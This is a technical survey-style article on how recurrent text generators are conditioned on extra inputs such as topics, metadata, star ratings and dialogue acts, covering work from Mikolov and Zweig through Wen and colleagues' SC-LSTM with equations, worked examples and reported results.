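# Conditioning recurrent text generators on extra inputs to control style and content

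## How an extra input changes what a text generator writes

A text generator is a program that produces text one word at a time. Most learned generators are language models, which assign a probability to every possible next word given the words so far, pick one, and repeat. Without further guidance, such a model writes text that resembles its training text. One way to request a polite reply, a ten-word summary or a sentence about a particular restaurant is to give the model a second input alongside the preceding words. This control input may hold a topic, a speaker's identity, a politeness level, a length, or a dialogue act, which is a formal statement of what a turn in a dialogue must convey. Researchers developed most methods for doing this on recurrent neural networks, starting with context vectors in 2012, and today's large language models use several of them.

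### Predicting one word at a time

A recurrent network reads a sequence item by item and carries a hidden state, a vector of numbers summarising what it has read, from step to step. At step $t$ it combines the latest word with the previous state:

$$h_t = \tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the word's embedding (a learned vector that represents the word), the matrices $W$ and the bias vector $b$ are learned in training, and tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. The network uses $h_t$ to compute a score for every word in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2013) describes how to generate text by drawing a word at random from those probabilities and feeding it back in as if it had come from a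 real text. The network is deterministic, so all the variety comes from the random draws.

Plain recurrent networks lose information about earlier words quickly. That hurts generation twice over, because a model that depends only on its last few words has little chance to recover when one of those words was a mistake. The usual remedy is long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network with a separate memory cell $m_t$:

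$$m_t = f_t \odot m_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(m_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. From the latest word and the previous hidden state, the network computes candidate content $g_t$ and three gates, $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$, which are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of each old cell value is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell passes to the hidden state. A cell can hold a value indefinitely if its forget gate stays at 1.

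Training adjusts the weights to make real text more probable. The probability of a whole text is the product of its word probabilities, and the training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of that product. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) shows that minimising this loss is maximum-likelihood estimation. The transformers behind current large language models use the same product formula and softmax, but they summarise the preceding words differently from recurrent networks.

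Perplexity, the standard test of a language model, is computed from the loss, and lower values are better. It is 2 raised to the average number of bits per word that the model uses to encode held-out text, where a word of probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4.

### Adding the control input

A conditional language model puts one more symbol, the control input $c$, into every factor of the product:

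$$p(w \mid c) = \prod_{t} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, c)$$

Training requires texts paired with a control input $c$, such as film reviews with star ratings. The loss is still cross-entropy on the words, but the model also receives the text's $c$ at every step. During generation, the user chooses $c$. For a simple label, $c$ is an embedding that the program looks up in a table and learns along with the other weights.

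When the control input is itself a sequence, such as a French sentence to translate, a table cannot encode it, so a second network, the encoder, does. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) used one LSTM to process the source sentence and another, the decoder, to generate the translation. The encoder's final state, 8,000 numbers in their models, became the decoder's starting state. Apart from that starting state, the decoder is an ordinary recurrent language model. The two networks are trained together, so the encoder learns to produce vectors that help the decoder predict the translation.

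The starting state is only one of the places where $c$ can enter:

- At the initial state, as in the translation models just described. The decoder receives the information once and has to keep it.
- At the input of every step. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, gave their decoder the encoder's summary again at each word. Ficler and Goldberg (2017), in *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, joined a vector of style labels to each word's embedding.
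- Inside the recurrent unit. Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015), in *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, added a term for the dialogue act to the memory cell, with an extra gate that switches off each item once the text has expressed it.
- At the output layer, where $c$ acts on the word scores and leaves the hidden state alone.
- In the text, as a special token in the source sentence or at the start of the output. The architecture then needs no change at all.

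Where the extra input $c$ enters the network matters because its signal has to last until the model uses it. If $c$ enters only at the initial state and a cell's forget gate stays at 0.9, about 12% of the starting value remains after 20 words. Sutskever and colleagues shortened the distance in a translation model by feeding in the source sentence backwards, which put its first words close to the first words of the translation. Perplexity fell from 5.8 to 4.7, although the information was the same.

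Repeating $c$ at every step removes the distance, but the best entry point is still unclear. Prabhumoye, Black and Salakhutdinov (2020), in *Exploring Controllable Text Generation Techniques*, surveyed the alternatives and found neither the initial state nor the step-by-step input conclusively better. They also warn that a small control vector can have little effect beside a large encoder state. Hoang, Haffari and Cohn (2016), in *Incorporating Side Information into Recurrent Neural Network Language Models*, found that keywords helped predict the text of talks more when added near the output than at the input.

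### A control input is a movable bias

Joining $c$ to the input looks like a change to what the network reads. Algebraically it is simpler than that. Write $[x; c]$ for the two vectors stacked into one, and split the weight matrix into the columns that multiply $x$ and those that multiply $c$:

$$W[x; c] = W_x x + W_c c$$

The second term does not depend on the word, so it is a constant vector as long as $c$ stays fixed, and it acts as a bias. The network therefore uses the same weights for every value of $c$, but a different bias for each. *Feature-wise transformations* (2018), a survey of conditioning methods across images, sound and text, describes the same equivalence and compares it with the main alternative, in which $c$ multiplies the network's internal values instead of shifting them.

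The derivation also covers several properties at once. If $c$ concatenates a sentiment embedding and a length embedding, $W_c c$ is the sum of a sentiment bias and a length bias. A combination of sentiment and length that never occurred in training still has a well-defined bias, which is one reason to hope the model can handle it.

A bias at the output layer is easy to follow by hand. Take a model with two possible next words, "great" with score 1.0 and "awful" with score 0.5. The softmax gives

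$$p(\text{great}) = \frac{e^{1.0}}{e^{1.0} + e^{0.5}} \approx 0.62$$

If a "negative" control input now adds −1 to the score of "great" and +1 to the score of "awful", the scores become 0.0 and 1.5, and $p(\text{great})$ falls to about 0.18. The model will still write "great" in nearly one draw out of five.

In this example, the shift is the same at every position in the sentence. This is crude, because a negative review may well use "great" after "not". A bias lower in the network avoids this problem. It passes through tanh and the gates together with the preceding words, so the same $c$ can raise the score of "great" in one context and lower it in another. Hoang and colleagues describe the simplest output-layer version as a product of two models, a language model and a list of word preferences that depends only on $c$. Either can make a word unlikely by giving it a low probability. They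 got their best results by passing $c$ and the hidden state through one more layer before the word scores, which lets the two interact.

### The control input as evidence

Bayes' rule gives a second reading of the same numbers:

$$p(w \mid c) \propto p(w)\, p(c \mid w)$$

The probability of a text under a control input $c$ is proportional to its ordinary probability times the probability that such a text would carry $c$. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so the score that $c$ adds to a word equals $\log p(c \mid w)$, up to a constant. In the example, the control input raised the score of "awful" relative to "great" by 2, so "awful" is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as "great" to come with the label "negative".

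The rule also runs backwards, and this turns a conditional generator into a classifier. Score the given text once under each label, multiply by how common the label is, and choose the largest result. Let a "positive" input do the reverse of the negative one, adding +1 to "great" and −1 to "awful". Then "awful" has probability 0.82 under "negative" and 0.076 under "positive". If two fifths of all reviews are negative, a review that reads "awful" is negative with probability

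$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.82}{0.4 \times 0.82 + 0.6 \times 0.076} \approx 0.88$$

*Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues, 2017) compared two LSTMs on news, reviews and encyclopedia articles. One was a generator with a label embedding and a label-specific bias at its output layer, and the other was a classifier trained directly to predict the label. With full training data, the direct classifier was more accurate on all six datasets, by 92.1% to 90.6% on one news collection and by 59.6% to 52.7% on five-level review ratings. With at most 1,000 examples per class, the generator usually did better. It was also much more accurate when the classes arrived one after another and the model could not revisit earlier ones, scoring 95.7% against 8.3% on a set of 14 article types. In that test the researchers froze the shared network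 and learned only the label embedding and the bias for each new class, and these two vectors were enough to tie a label to its texts.

Researchers have revived the method with transformers. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) replaced the usual start-of-text token with one token per class, then classified each text by choosing the class that gave it the lowest cross-entropy. On a collection of online comments, their generator was less accurate overall than a standard classifier (79.8% against 90.6%) but more accurate on the group of comments with the lowest accuracy (61.4% against 53.3%). They attribute this gain to the generator having to account for the whole text, whereas a classifier can rely on a few telltale words.

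A useful way to check whether a label controls a model's output is to swap the label and compare the probabilities the model gives to the same text. If they hardly differ, setting the label will hardly change what the model writes.

Training does not guarantee that the label $c$ will affect what the model writes. The loss depends only on the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next, so using $c$ lowers the loss only as far as $c$ helps to predict those words. In Graves's formula, the gradient for each word score is the predicted probability minus 1 if the word came next, and the predicted probability itself if it did not. The bias that ties "awful" to "negative" therefore grows while "awful" appears in negative reviews more often than the model predicts, and stops growing once the two rates agree. If the labels had been assigned by coin toss, these updates would cancel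 out and the model would learn to ignore the labels. Aboulalaâ remarks that no term in a language model's objective refers to the world, which is why a plausible sentence need not be true. There is also no term for obeying the label. The label is evidence about what kind of text this is, so a user who sets it to "negative" is in effect saying that the text to come belongs with the texts labelled "negative" in training, including whatever else those texts tend to have in common.

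In Ficler and Goldberg's film-review model, some inputs influenced predictions much more than others. Giving the model six properties of each sentence lowered test perplexity only from 24.4 to 23.3, a reduction of about 0.07 bits per prediction. Perplexity rose to 27.5 when the model was given the wrong value for "personal voice", but only to 24.3 when it was given the wrong sentiment. Much of this difference probably comes from how the sentences were labeled. A sentence counted as personal if it contained "I" or "my", so that label comes close to specifying words that will appear. Each sentence's sentiment label was the score of the entire review, even if the sentence itself expressed no opinion.

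A good label can also lose its influence partway through a text. Once a review has begun "a dull, lifeless", the opening largely determines the next words, and the label "negative" adds almost nothing. *The Neural Noisy Channel* (Yu, Blunsom and colleagues, 2016) describes this effect in encoder-decoders, where highly predictive openings "explain away" the input and the model is poorly trained to use it. The paper's remedy applies Bayes' rule during generation to favor outputs from which a second, reversed model can recover the input. On headline writing with a million training pairs, this raised a word-overlap score from 31.3 to 32.0, and to 33.2 when combined with the ordinary model. Adding a language model alone brought no improvement, so the gain came from requiring that the input be recoverable from the output. With 3.8 million pairs, the reversed model's advantage shrank to 0.3 points.

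### Scoring what comes out

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text, so experiments on control also need scores for the new text it generates. The most common is BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed in *BLEU* as an inexpensive substitute for human judges of translation. It takes the shares of the output's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in a human reference text, and multiplies the geometric mean of the four shares by a penalty for outputs that are too short. Against the reference "the food here is really good", the output "the food here is very good" has shares of 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, which gives a BLEU of 0.54. The output "the food here is really bad" scores 0.76 because its longer sequences match the reference more often. A generator can therefore get a high BLEU score while getting wrong the one word that the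 control input was meant to set.

When the control input lists facts to convey, Wen and colleagues count errors more directly with the slot error rate, $(p + q)/N$, where $N$ is the number of slots requested (attributes such as food type or price range), $p$ is the number missing from the output, and $q$ is the number of redundant ones. If a request has four slots and the output omits the price but gives the area twice, the rate is (1 + 1)/4, or 50%. The count relies on exact matching, so it works for names and prices but cannot check yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a restaurant allows children, which can be worded in many ways.

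## 2012 to 2016: Context vectors and metadata in recurrent language models

A speech recogniser usually proposes several transcriptions of the same recording, and a language model helps it choose the most plausible one. Better prediction means fewer wrong words. That is what Mikolov and Zweig (2012) were after in *Context Dependent Recurrent Neural Network Language Model*, when they gave a recurrent network an extra "feature layer":

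$$s(t) = \sigma\big(U w(t) + W s(t-1) + F f(t)\big), \qquad y(t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(V s(t) + G f(t)\big)$$

Here $w(t)$ is the current word, $s(t)$ the hidden state, $y(t)$ the probabilities of the next word, and $\sigma$ a function that maps each number into the range from 0 to 1. The feature vector $f(t)$ feeds into the hidden state through the matrix $F$ and directly into the word scores through $G$, so it supplies one adjustable bias to the hidden layer and another to the output layer.

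### Topics as an aid to prediction

Mikolov and Zweig used $f(t)$ to represent the topics of the preceding 50 words, which they recomputed before each prediction with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA). LDA is a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents and describes any text as a mixture of these groups. This mixture is not strictly a control input, since it summarises words the network has already read. But they pointed out that the same layer could hold information from outside the text, such as who is speaking or what a user of voice search is interested in.

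They gave two reasons for the design. First, earlier topic-dependent systems often trained a separate language model for each topic, which splits the training data. With 40 topics and the 930,000 training words of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, each model would train on about 23,000 words on average, while a single network with a feature layer trains on all 930,000. Second, a recurrent network has trouble learning to keep information over many steps, because the training signal fades as it travels back through them. If the topic is supplied with every word, the network does not have to retain it.

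Running LDA again at every word is slow, so they also tried a shortcut that updates the topic vector as each word comes in:

$$f(t) = \frac{1}{Z}\, f(t-1)^{\gamma}\; t_{w(t)}^{\,1-\gamma}$$

The vector $t_{w(t)}$ holds the topic proportions of the latest word, $Z$ rescales the result so that it sums to 1, and $\gamma$ sets how slowly the topic changes.

On the Penn Treebank, exact LDA topic features lowered test perplexity from 225.0 to 187.4 for a network with 10 hidden units, and from 142.1 to 126.4 for one with 100. The relative gain shrank from 17% to 11% as the network grew, presumably because a larger network can track more of the topic by itself. On the smaller network, the shortcut with $\gamma$ at 0.95 did as well as exact LDA (187.5).

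The gains in speech recognition were smaller. On recordings of *Wall Street Journal* text, using 20 topics cut the word error rate from 16.2% to 15.8% for a model with 10 hidden units. With 200 hidden units and 40 topics, the error rate fell only from 14.7% to 14.6%, although perplexity on the development data had fallen from 89 to 84. Mikolov and Zweig showed that a topic vector helps a network predict text, but they did not generate any, so it remained unclear whether someone could steer a network by setting the vector by hand.

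### Beer reviews, one character at a time

Three years later, in *Generative Concatenative Nets Jointly Learn to Write and Classify Reviews*, Lipton, Vikram and McAuley (2015) used the extra input to control what a network wrote. They trained LSTMs on up to 242,000 reviews from BeerAdvocate, a website where some reviewers have written hundreds of reviews each, often in a fixed personal format. The control input was the reviewer, the beer, the beer's category or the star rating. The networks wrote character by character, so they didn't need a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words and could learn punctuation habits and misspellings.

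Generating text one character at a time makes the memory problem much worse, since a review can take a thousand steps. A starting value that fades by a tenth at each step is practically gone after 500. Lipton and colleagues therefore joined the control input to every character, so the network didn't have to remember it and could use its memory for the text. However, a constant input doesn't record what the text has already covered, a problem that dialogue systems soon had to solve.

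Networks with large control inputs were slow to train from scratch, so the researchers first trained an ordinary character model until it stopped improving. They then copied its weights into the new network and set the weights from the control input to the first hidden layer to zero. The new network therefore made the same predictions as the old one at first, and training continued from there. Setting weights to zero is usually a bad idea because hidden units with identical weights receive identical updates and stay identical, but the copied weights already made these units different.

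Lipton and colleagues say that this procedure guarantees a lower loss than the plain character model's. That can hold at best for the training text. On test reviews, telling the network which beer the review was about made mean perplexity worse:

| Control input | Mean perplexity | Median perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.22 |
| Star rating | 2.94 | 2.07 |
| Beer | 4.48 | 2.17 |
| Author | 2.26 | 2.03 |
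| Author and beer | 2.25 | 1.98 |

These figures are per character. The medians are more reliable than the means, since a few reviews with enormous perplexities dominate the latter. By either measure, knowing the reviewer helped prediction more than knowing the beer. This surprised the researchers, because the beer determines the category and suggests which names will appear.

To find out what the network had learned about each label, they ran it in reverse as a classifier. It identified the correct author from nearly 1,000 in 91.9% of cases, compared with 91.3% for a conventional classifier built on counts of words and short phrases. It identified the correct beer in only 12.8% of cases, compared with 24.3% for the conventional classifier, so the reviews contained a good deal of information about the beer that the network had not learned to use. On five beer categories, it reached about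 89%, compared with 93.4%, and most of its mistakes confused stouts with porters, which are closely related styles.

The network conditioned on star ratings recognised 493 of 500 clearly positive reviews but only 294 of 500 clearly negative ones, while the conventional classifier recognised 458 and 459. This suggests that low ratings influenced the text less than high ratings did. The network received the rating as a single number between −1 and 1, so the bias for three stars was exactly halfway between the biases for one and five. The rating's effect on the text still depended on how words were combined. Inserting "not" lowered the rating the network inferred from "this beer is great" and raised the one it inferred from "this beer is bad".

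The evidence on generated text is weaker because it consists of examples. Given the user Mosstrooper and a beer that Mosstrooper had not reviewed in the training data, the network generated a review that spelled out the section headings in Mosstrooper's usual way and mentioned a golden colour, citrus and wheat, as the real review did. A five-star setting produced a glowing review of a beer that tasted of "coffee, chocolate, and coffee". A review in the fruit-beer category opened by thanking a user who does not exist. Nobody counted how often such reviews matched the requested author or rating.

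### Once, or at every word

Lipton and colleagues argued for repetition but did not train a network that received the input only once. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Context-aware Natural Language Generation with Recurrent Neural Networks*, came closer to a direct test, on millions of Amazon reviews and 230,000 hotel reviews from TripAdvisor. Their first model turned the product and the star rating into a vector $h_C$ and used it as the network's starting state. The second also offered $h_C$ to the output layer at every word, through a gate:

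$$p(x_{t+1}) \propto \exp\!\big(O_{x_{t+1}}^{\top}(h_t + m_t \odot h_C)\big), \qquad m_t = \sigma(V h_t + b)$$

$O_{x}$ is the output vector of word $x$. The gate $m_t$ depends on the hidden state, so it can open just before a product feature is named and stay shut where grammar alone determines the next word. The words at which the trained model's gate opened widest were mostly about the product or the writer's opinion.

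On book reviews, perplexity was 27.5 without a control input, 26.6 with the starting state and 24.9 with the gate. On hotel reviews, it was 23.6, 23.1 and 21.2. The starting state achieved a third of the gated model's improvement on book reviews but only a fifth on hotel reviews, which are about four times as long. Within each collection, the gated model's lead also grew with review length, as one would expect if the starting state fades. Tang and colleagues did not report a model that repeats the input without a gate, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the gate and how much from repetition.

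They did test the gated model's output. Paid online judges took 52.5% of the generated reviews for real ones but accepted 77.9% of the genuine reviews, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. A sentiment classifier trained on real reviews separated positive from negative about as well on generated text as on real text. When it had to predict one of five star ratings, its score for combined precision and recall was higher on generated book reviews than on real ones (0.53 against 0.48) but lower on generated hotel reviews (0.40 against 0.53). The hotel reviews were the longest and had by far the least training data.

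For image captioning, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) reported in *Show and Tell* that feeding a vector describing the image to an LSTM at every step gave worse captions than feeding it once, before the first word, because the network picked up noise in the vector and overfitted more easily. This does not really contradict the work on reviews, because a star rating is a single clean number, whereas an image vector has thousands of noisy entries that a network can use to memorise its training captions. Captions are also short, so a starting state has less time to fade.

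In *Where to put the Image in an Image Caption Generator*, Tanti, Gatt and Camilleri (2017) compared four places to supply the image under the same conditions: the starting state, the first input, every input, and a layer after the recurrent network. They tuned each version separately and trained it three times on each of three datasets. On the largest dataset, scores on CIDEr, a measure of word overlap with human captions, ranged narrowly from 0.774 for supplying the image at every input to 0.818 for supplying it in the starting state.

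They also measured how well the network retained the image. They ran a 20-word caption through a trained network twice, once with the right image and once with a random one, and compared the vectors from which the network predicts each word. When the image entered at the start, the two vectors grew more alike as the caption went on, so the image had less and less influence. Repeating the image preserved more of the difference, and adding it after the recurrent network preserved all of it. Repeating the image retained more of it than using it to set the starting state, but gave slightly lower-scoring captions. It also produced the most copied captions. On the largest dataset, 63% of them appeared word for word in the training data, compared with 52% when the image set the starting state and 41% when it was added after the recurrent network. Retaining the signal is useful in long texts, but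 it does not guarantee that the network uses it well.

### Hidden layer or output layer

A repeated input can go into the hidden layer, where it mixes with the preceding words, or directly to the word scores. Comparisons of the two mostly measure perplexity, and their results conflict. *Document Context Language Models* (Ji, Cohn and colleagues, 2015) used the network's final state from the previous sentence as the extra input for the next one. On the Penn Treebank, the hidden layer gave lower perplexity than the direct route (66.4 against 68.5, with 71.9 for a model that ignored earlier sentences). On a larger news collection, the two were nearly equal (172.9 against 173.5).

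Hoang and colleagues found only a modest advantage in adding metadata near the output rather than at the input. On one test set of TED talks, their plain model had a perplexity of 53.1. Keywords at the input left it between 52.9 and 53.7, depending on how the network combined them with the words, while keywords passed through an extra layer near the output lowered it to 51.7. Adding the talks' titles worsened predictions on one of the three test sets, probably because titles are short and little remained of them after the researchers removed common words. The network learned to connect keywords with a subject even across languages, so English keywords lowered perplexity on the French version of the talks from 44.0 to 40.8, a larger improvement than French titles gave.

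*Improving Context Aware Language Models* (Jaech and Ostendorf, 2017) resolves part of the disagreement by testing the entry points separately and together on three very different collections. For comments on Reddit, a discussion site, the control input was the forum in which a comment appeared. A bias at the output cut perplexity from 75.2 to 68.0, and adding a bias in the hidden layer made no further difference. The output bias can work well here because a forum about basketball, for example, has its own vocabulary, and the bias can raise the probability of those words directly. The hidden-layer bias was essential for tweets in nine languages, which the network read character by character. When the network was run in reverse to identify a tweet's language, it was correct for 49.7% of tweets with the output bias alone and 91.4% with both biases. Spanish and Portuguese use nearly the same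 letters but combine them differently, so a fixed preference for some letters over others does little to distinguish the two languages.

The label's usefulness also depended on how much information it added. Conditioning on the forum lowered perplexity by 24.6% for comments about one television series, but by 2.5% for a general forum of jokes. The language label lowered it by less than 5%, because a network can infer that a text is in Spanish from the first few words. Jaech and Ostendorf conclude that a control input is unlikely to improve prediction if it is easy to guess from the text.

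An input that barely improves perplexity may still be useful for control. In the third collection, transcripts of arguments before the US Supreme Court, the control inputs were the case, the speaker and the speaker's role. Adding the role to the case and speaker lowered perplexity only from 29.6 to 29.4, but changing the role changed the text generated for Elena Kagan, who appears in the transcripts first as an advocate and later as a justice. The model's most probable sentence for her opened with the formal address to the Chief Justice when the role was set to "advocate", and with "Well, I don't think that's right" when it was set to "justice".

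### Letting the control input change the weights

All these designs add a bias. In *Low-Rank RNN Adaptation for Context-Aware Language Modeling* (2017), Jaech and Ostendorf let the control input $c$ alter the recurrent weights as well:

$$h_t = \sigma\big((W + L_c R_c)\,[w_t, h_{t-1}] + V c + b\big)$$

$L_c$ and $R_c$ are thin matrices that the network computes from $c$. Their product has the same size as $W$ but a low rank (between 2 and 20 in the experiments), so it can change $W$ in only a few independent directions. Most of what the network learns is therefore shared across all values of $c$. If $L_c$ and $R_c$ are zero, the ordinary bias remains.

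A bias shifts the hidden units by the same amount whatever the input words, while altered weights change how the network responds to each word. Hotel reviews show why it helps for a control input to interact with the preceding words. "Enough" is only 3% more likely in a five-star review than in a one-star review, but "do enough", as in "the staff could not do enough for you", is 30 times as likely. An output bias can capture only the small difference for "enough" by itself. A hidden-layer bias captures some of the larger difference for "do enough", and altered weights did better in the example that the researchers examined.

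They compared the three designs on six datasets. Each cell below gives the perplexity and, in brackets, the model's accuracy when used in reverse to predict the label from the text.

| Text and control input | None | Output bias | Output and hidden bias | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 4 sections | 96.2 | 95.1 (90.6%) | 93.8 (89.7%) | 92.3 (90.6%) |
| Encyclopedia, 14 categories | 44.1 | 40.4 (95.5%) | 39.5 (97.8%) | 37.7 (98.2%) |
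| Hotel reviews, hotel and rating | 51.6 | 48.8 (51.9%) | 48.3 (56.0%) | 48.2 (58.2%) |
| Yelp reviews, rating | 67.1 | 66.9 (51.6%) | 66.8 (56.9%) | 66.2 (58.8%) |
| Tweets, 9 languages | 6.35 | 6.29 (43.0%) | 6.17 (91.5%) | 6.07 (93.3%) |
| Tweets, map coordinates | 4.64 | 4.63 (29.9%) | 4.54 (42.2%) | 4.52 (63.5%) |

Altering the weights gave the lowest perplexity in every comparison and the best or tied-for-best accuracy. The comparisons keep the recurrent layer the same size, which lets the new design have more parameters. Jaech and Ostendorf defend this by arguing that the network can compute the altered weights once per text, so running it takes almost no extra computation.

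Differences in perplexity are a poor guide to differences in accuracy. On Yelp, the three designs differ by 1% in perplexity and by seven percentage points in accuracy. On the tweets with coordinates, accuracy more than doubles while perplexity barely changes. A rating from one to five stars carries at most $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits of information. An ideal model without the rating could infer it from the text as it went along, so supplying it in advance saves at most 2.3 bits per review on average. Spread over the 142 words of an average Yelp review, that is 0.016 bits per word, or about 1.1% of perplexity. The measured gain of 1.3% is slightly larger, which is possible because the real unconditioned model is not ideal. Perplexity therefore reveals very little about whether a model uses the ratings. Reverse classification is a more sensitive test, and in preliminary experiments on Yelp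 its results correlated closely (about 0.95) with those of a separately trained classifier, the usual check on generated text.

Researchers have since returned to using metadata to aid prediction, now in pretraining large language models. The method in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) puts each document's web address before its text, then drops the addresses near the end of training so that the finished model works without them. This sped up training by as much as 33%, and prompting the finished model with suitable metadata could reduce harmful outputs. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that only fine-grained metadata speeds up training, much as labels helped most with the narrow Reddit forums.

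*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages whose hidden properties the researchers could set, and found that models trained with metadata were worse at inferring those properties from a short stretch of text. Lipton and colleagues had repeated the author's name at every character so that the network would not have to remember it, but a network that always receives the label also has less need to learn to infer it.

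## 2015: Controlling content with dialogue acts (Wen et al.)

A spoken dialogue system, such as a telephone service that finds restaurants, decides what to say before deciding how to say it. The dialogue manager chooses a dialogue act, such as inform(name=Seven Days, food=Chinese), and the generator turns it into a sentence like "Seven Days serves Chinese food". The sentence must express every requested slot exactly once. If it omits the food, the caller has to ask again, and if it mentions the food twice, it sounds broken. This standard is stricter than the one for generated reviews, which can match their star ratings more or less well.

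In 2015 most working dialogue systems filled in handwritten templates. Templates rarely leave out a slot, but their sentences are stiff and repetitive, and every new subject needs new rules. The main statistical alternative trained a separate language model for each class of dialogue act. This split the training data among the models, as the topic models before Mikolov and Zweig's had done, and the method had to generate many candidate sentences to find one with the right slots.

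A single recurrent network can learn from all the data if it receives the dialogue act as a control input. Wen and colleagues at the University of Cambridge found that the network still omitted some slots and duplicated others, even when it received the act at every word. This is because a constant control input acts as a bias, so it pushes towards food words just as strongly after the sentence has named the food as before. Only the hidden state can record that the food has been named, and the network has to learn to do this from a few thousand sentences.

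### Placeholders for names and values

Most restaurant names occur too rarely in a small training set for a network to learn how to use them. Wen and colleagues therefore delexicalised the text, replacing each slot value with a placeholder for its slot. They trained the network on the result and put the real values back after generation. In an example from a 2015 talk they gave, "Seven Days serves Chinese" becomes "NAME serves FOOD". The network can then learn the same pattern from every sentence about a restaurant's cuisine. The control input becomes a vector of zeros and ones, with one entry for each type of act and each slot.

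The method hides information that the surrounding words depend on. "Serves FOOD food" works when the value is "Italian", but "fast food" produces "serves fast food food", an example from *A Deep Ensemble Model with Slot Alignment for Sequence-to-Sequence Natural Language Generation* (2018). That paper's generator used placeholders that record whether the value begins with a vowel and whether it names a cuisine, so the network could choose between "a" and "an" and drop the second "food". Sharma, He and colleagues (2016), in *Natural Language Generation in Dialogue using Lexicalized and Delexicalized Data*, gave the network the words of each value alongside its slot. When the caller had no preference, their baselines, which received only slots, produced "You are looking for a dontcare restaurant right?" The network that also received the values produced a question about a restaurant serving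 any kind of food. On a dataset with only 1,200 training sentences, five judges rated its output 3.84 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for a similar generator without the values.

### A handwritten switch

The first Cambridge generator dealt with repetition by a fixed rule. Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic Language Generation in Dialogue using Recurrent Neural Networks*, turned down a slot's part of the control vector once its placeholder had appeared in the output:

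$$f_{s,t} = f_s\,\delta^{\,t-t_s}$$

Here $f_s$ is the part of the vector that stands for slot $s$, $t_s$ is the step at which the placeholder appeared, and $\delta$ is a number from 0 to 1. With $\delta = 1$ the control input stays constant. With $\delta = 0.7$ about a third of it remains after three more words, and with $\delta = 0$ it vanishes at once. The researchers compared these three settings without using slot errors to choose among the outputs. Switching slots off substantially raised BLEU and reduced slot errors, and $\delta = 0$ worked best.

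The full system generated 20 candidates for each act and chose one using several scores, including the number of slot errors. On 1,039 test examples with 1,848 slots, its chosen sentences contained no slot errors, while the best class-based model made about 48. About 60 paid online judges preferred the network's single best sentence to the output of a handwritten generator that had been tuned over a long period in 55% of comparisons. When the network varied its wording by drawing from its five best sentences, they preferred its output in 63%.

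The rule works only if the program can detect when the sentence expresses a slot. This is easy for a food type or a phone number, which leaves a placeholder in the text. Slots such as kids-allowed=no and food=dontcare leave no placeholder, because people express them in various ways. The first may appear as "does not allow children" or "no kids", and the second as "if you do not care what food they serve". The rule therefore never applies to such slots, and the network receives the same signal to mention them until the sentence ends.

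As a stopgap, the researchers trained a separate classifier to detect which slots a candidate expressed, based on its wording. The classifier helped more on requests with yes/no and "don't care" slots than on the test set as a whole, but the improvement was only 1.5%. In their next paper, they called its handling of unusual slots "rather arbitrary".

### A gate that learns when a slot is done

The semantically conditioned LSTM, or SC-LSTM, replaces the handwritten switch with a learned one. Wen and colleagues kept the dialogue act in a vector $d_t$ of its own, next to the LSTM's memory cell, and added a reading gate $r_t$ that shrinks the vector as the text proceeds:

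$$r_t = \sigma\big(W_{xr} x_t + \alpha W_{hr} h_{t-1}\big), \qquad d_t = r_t \odot d_{t-1}$$

The starting vector $d_0$ holds a 1 for the type of act and for each requested slot. At each step the gate receives the embedding $x_t$ of the latest word and the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$, and computes a number between 0 and 1 for every entry of the vector. The matrix $W_{xr}$ detects single keywords, and $W_{hr}$ detects longer phrases, since the hidden state carries the preceding words. The constant $\alpha$, which Wen and colleagues set to 0.5, balances the two. For example, the gate can recognise that "does not allow children" settles the kids-allowed slot by reacting to "children" when the hidden state shows that "not allow" came before.

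What remains of the act then enters the memory cell:

$$m_t = f_t \odot m_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t + \tanh(W_{dc} d_t)$$

The first two terms are the ordinary LSTM update. The third bypasses the input gate, so an open slot adds to the cell at every step. Once the slot closes, it adds nothing more, and the forget gate $f_t$ determines how quickly its earlier contributions fade.

The sentence "NAME serves FOOD." illustrates the mechanism. The gate values below are invented, and each cell lists the value for the name slot, then the value for the food slot.

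| Latest word | Gate $r_t$ (name, food) | Act vector $d_t$ (name, food) | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start of sentence) | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.99 | NAME |
| NAME | 0.03, 0.98 | 0.03, 0.97 | serves |
| serves | 0.95, 0.97 | 0.03, 0.94 | FOOD |
| FOOD | 0.90, 0.04 | 0.03, 0.04 | full stop |
| full stop | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.02, 0.03 | (end of sentence) |

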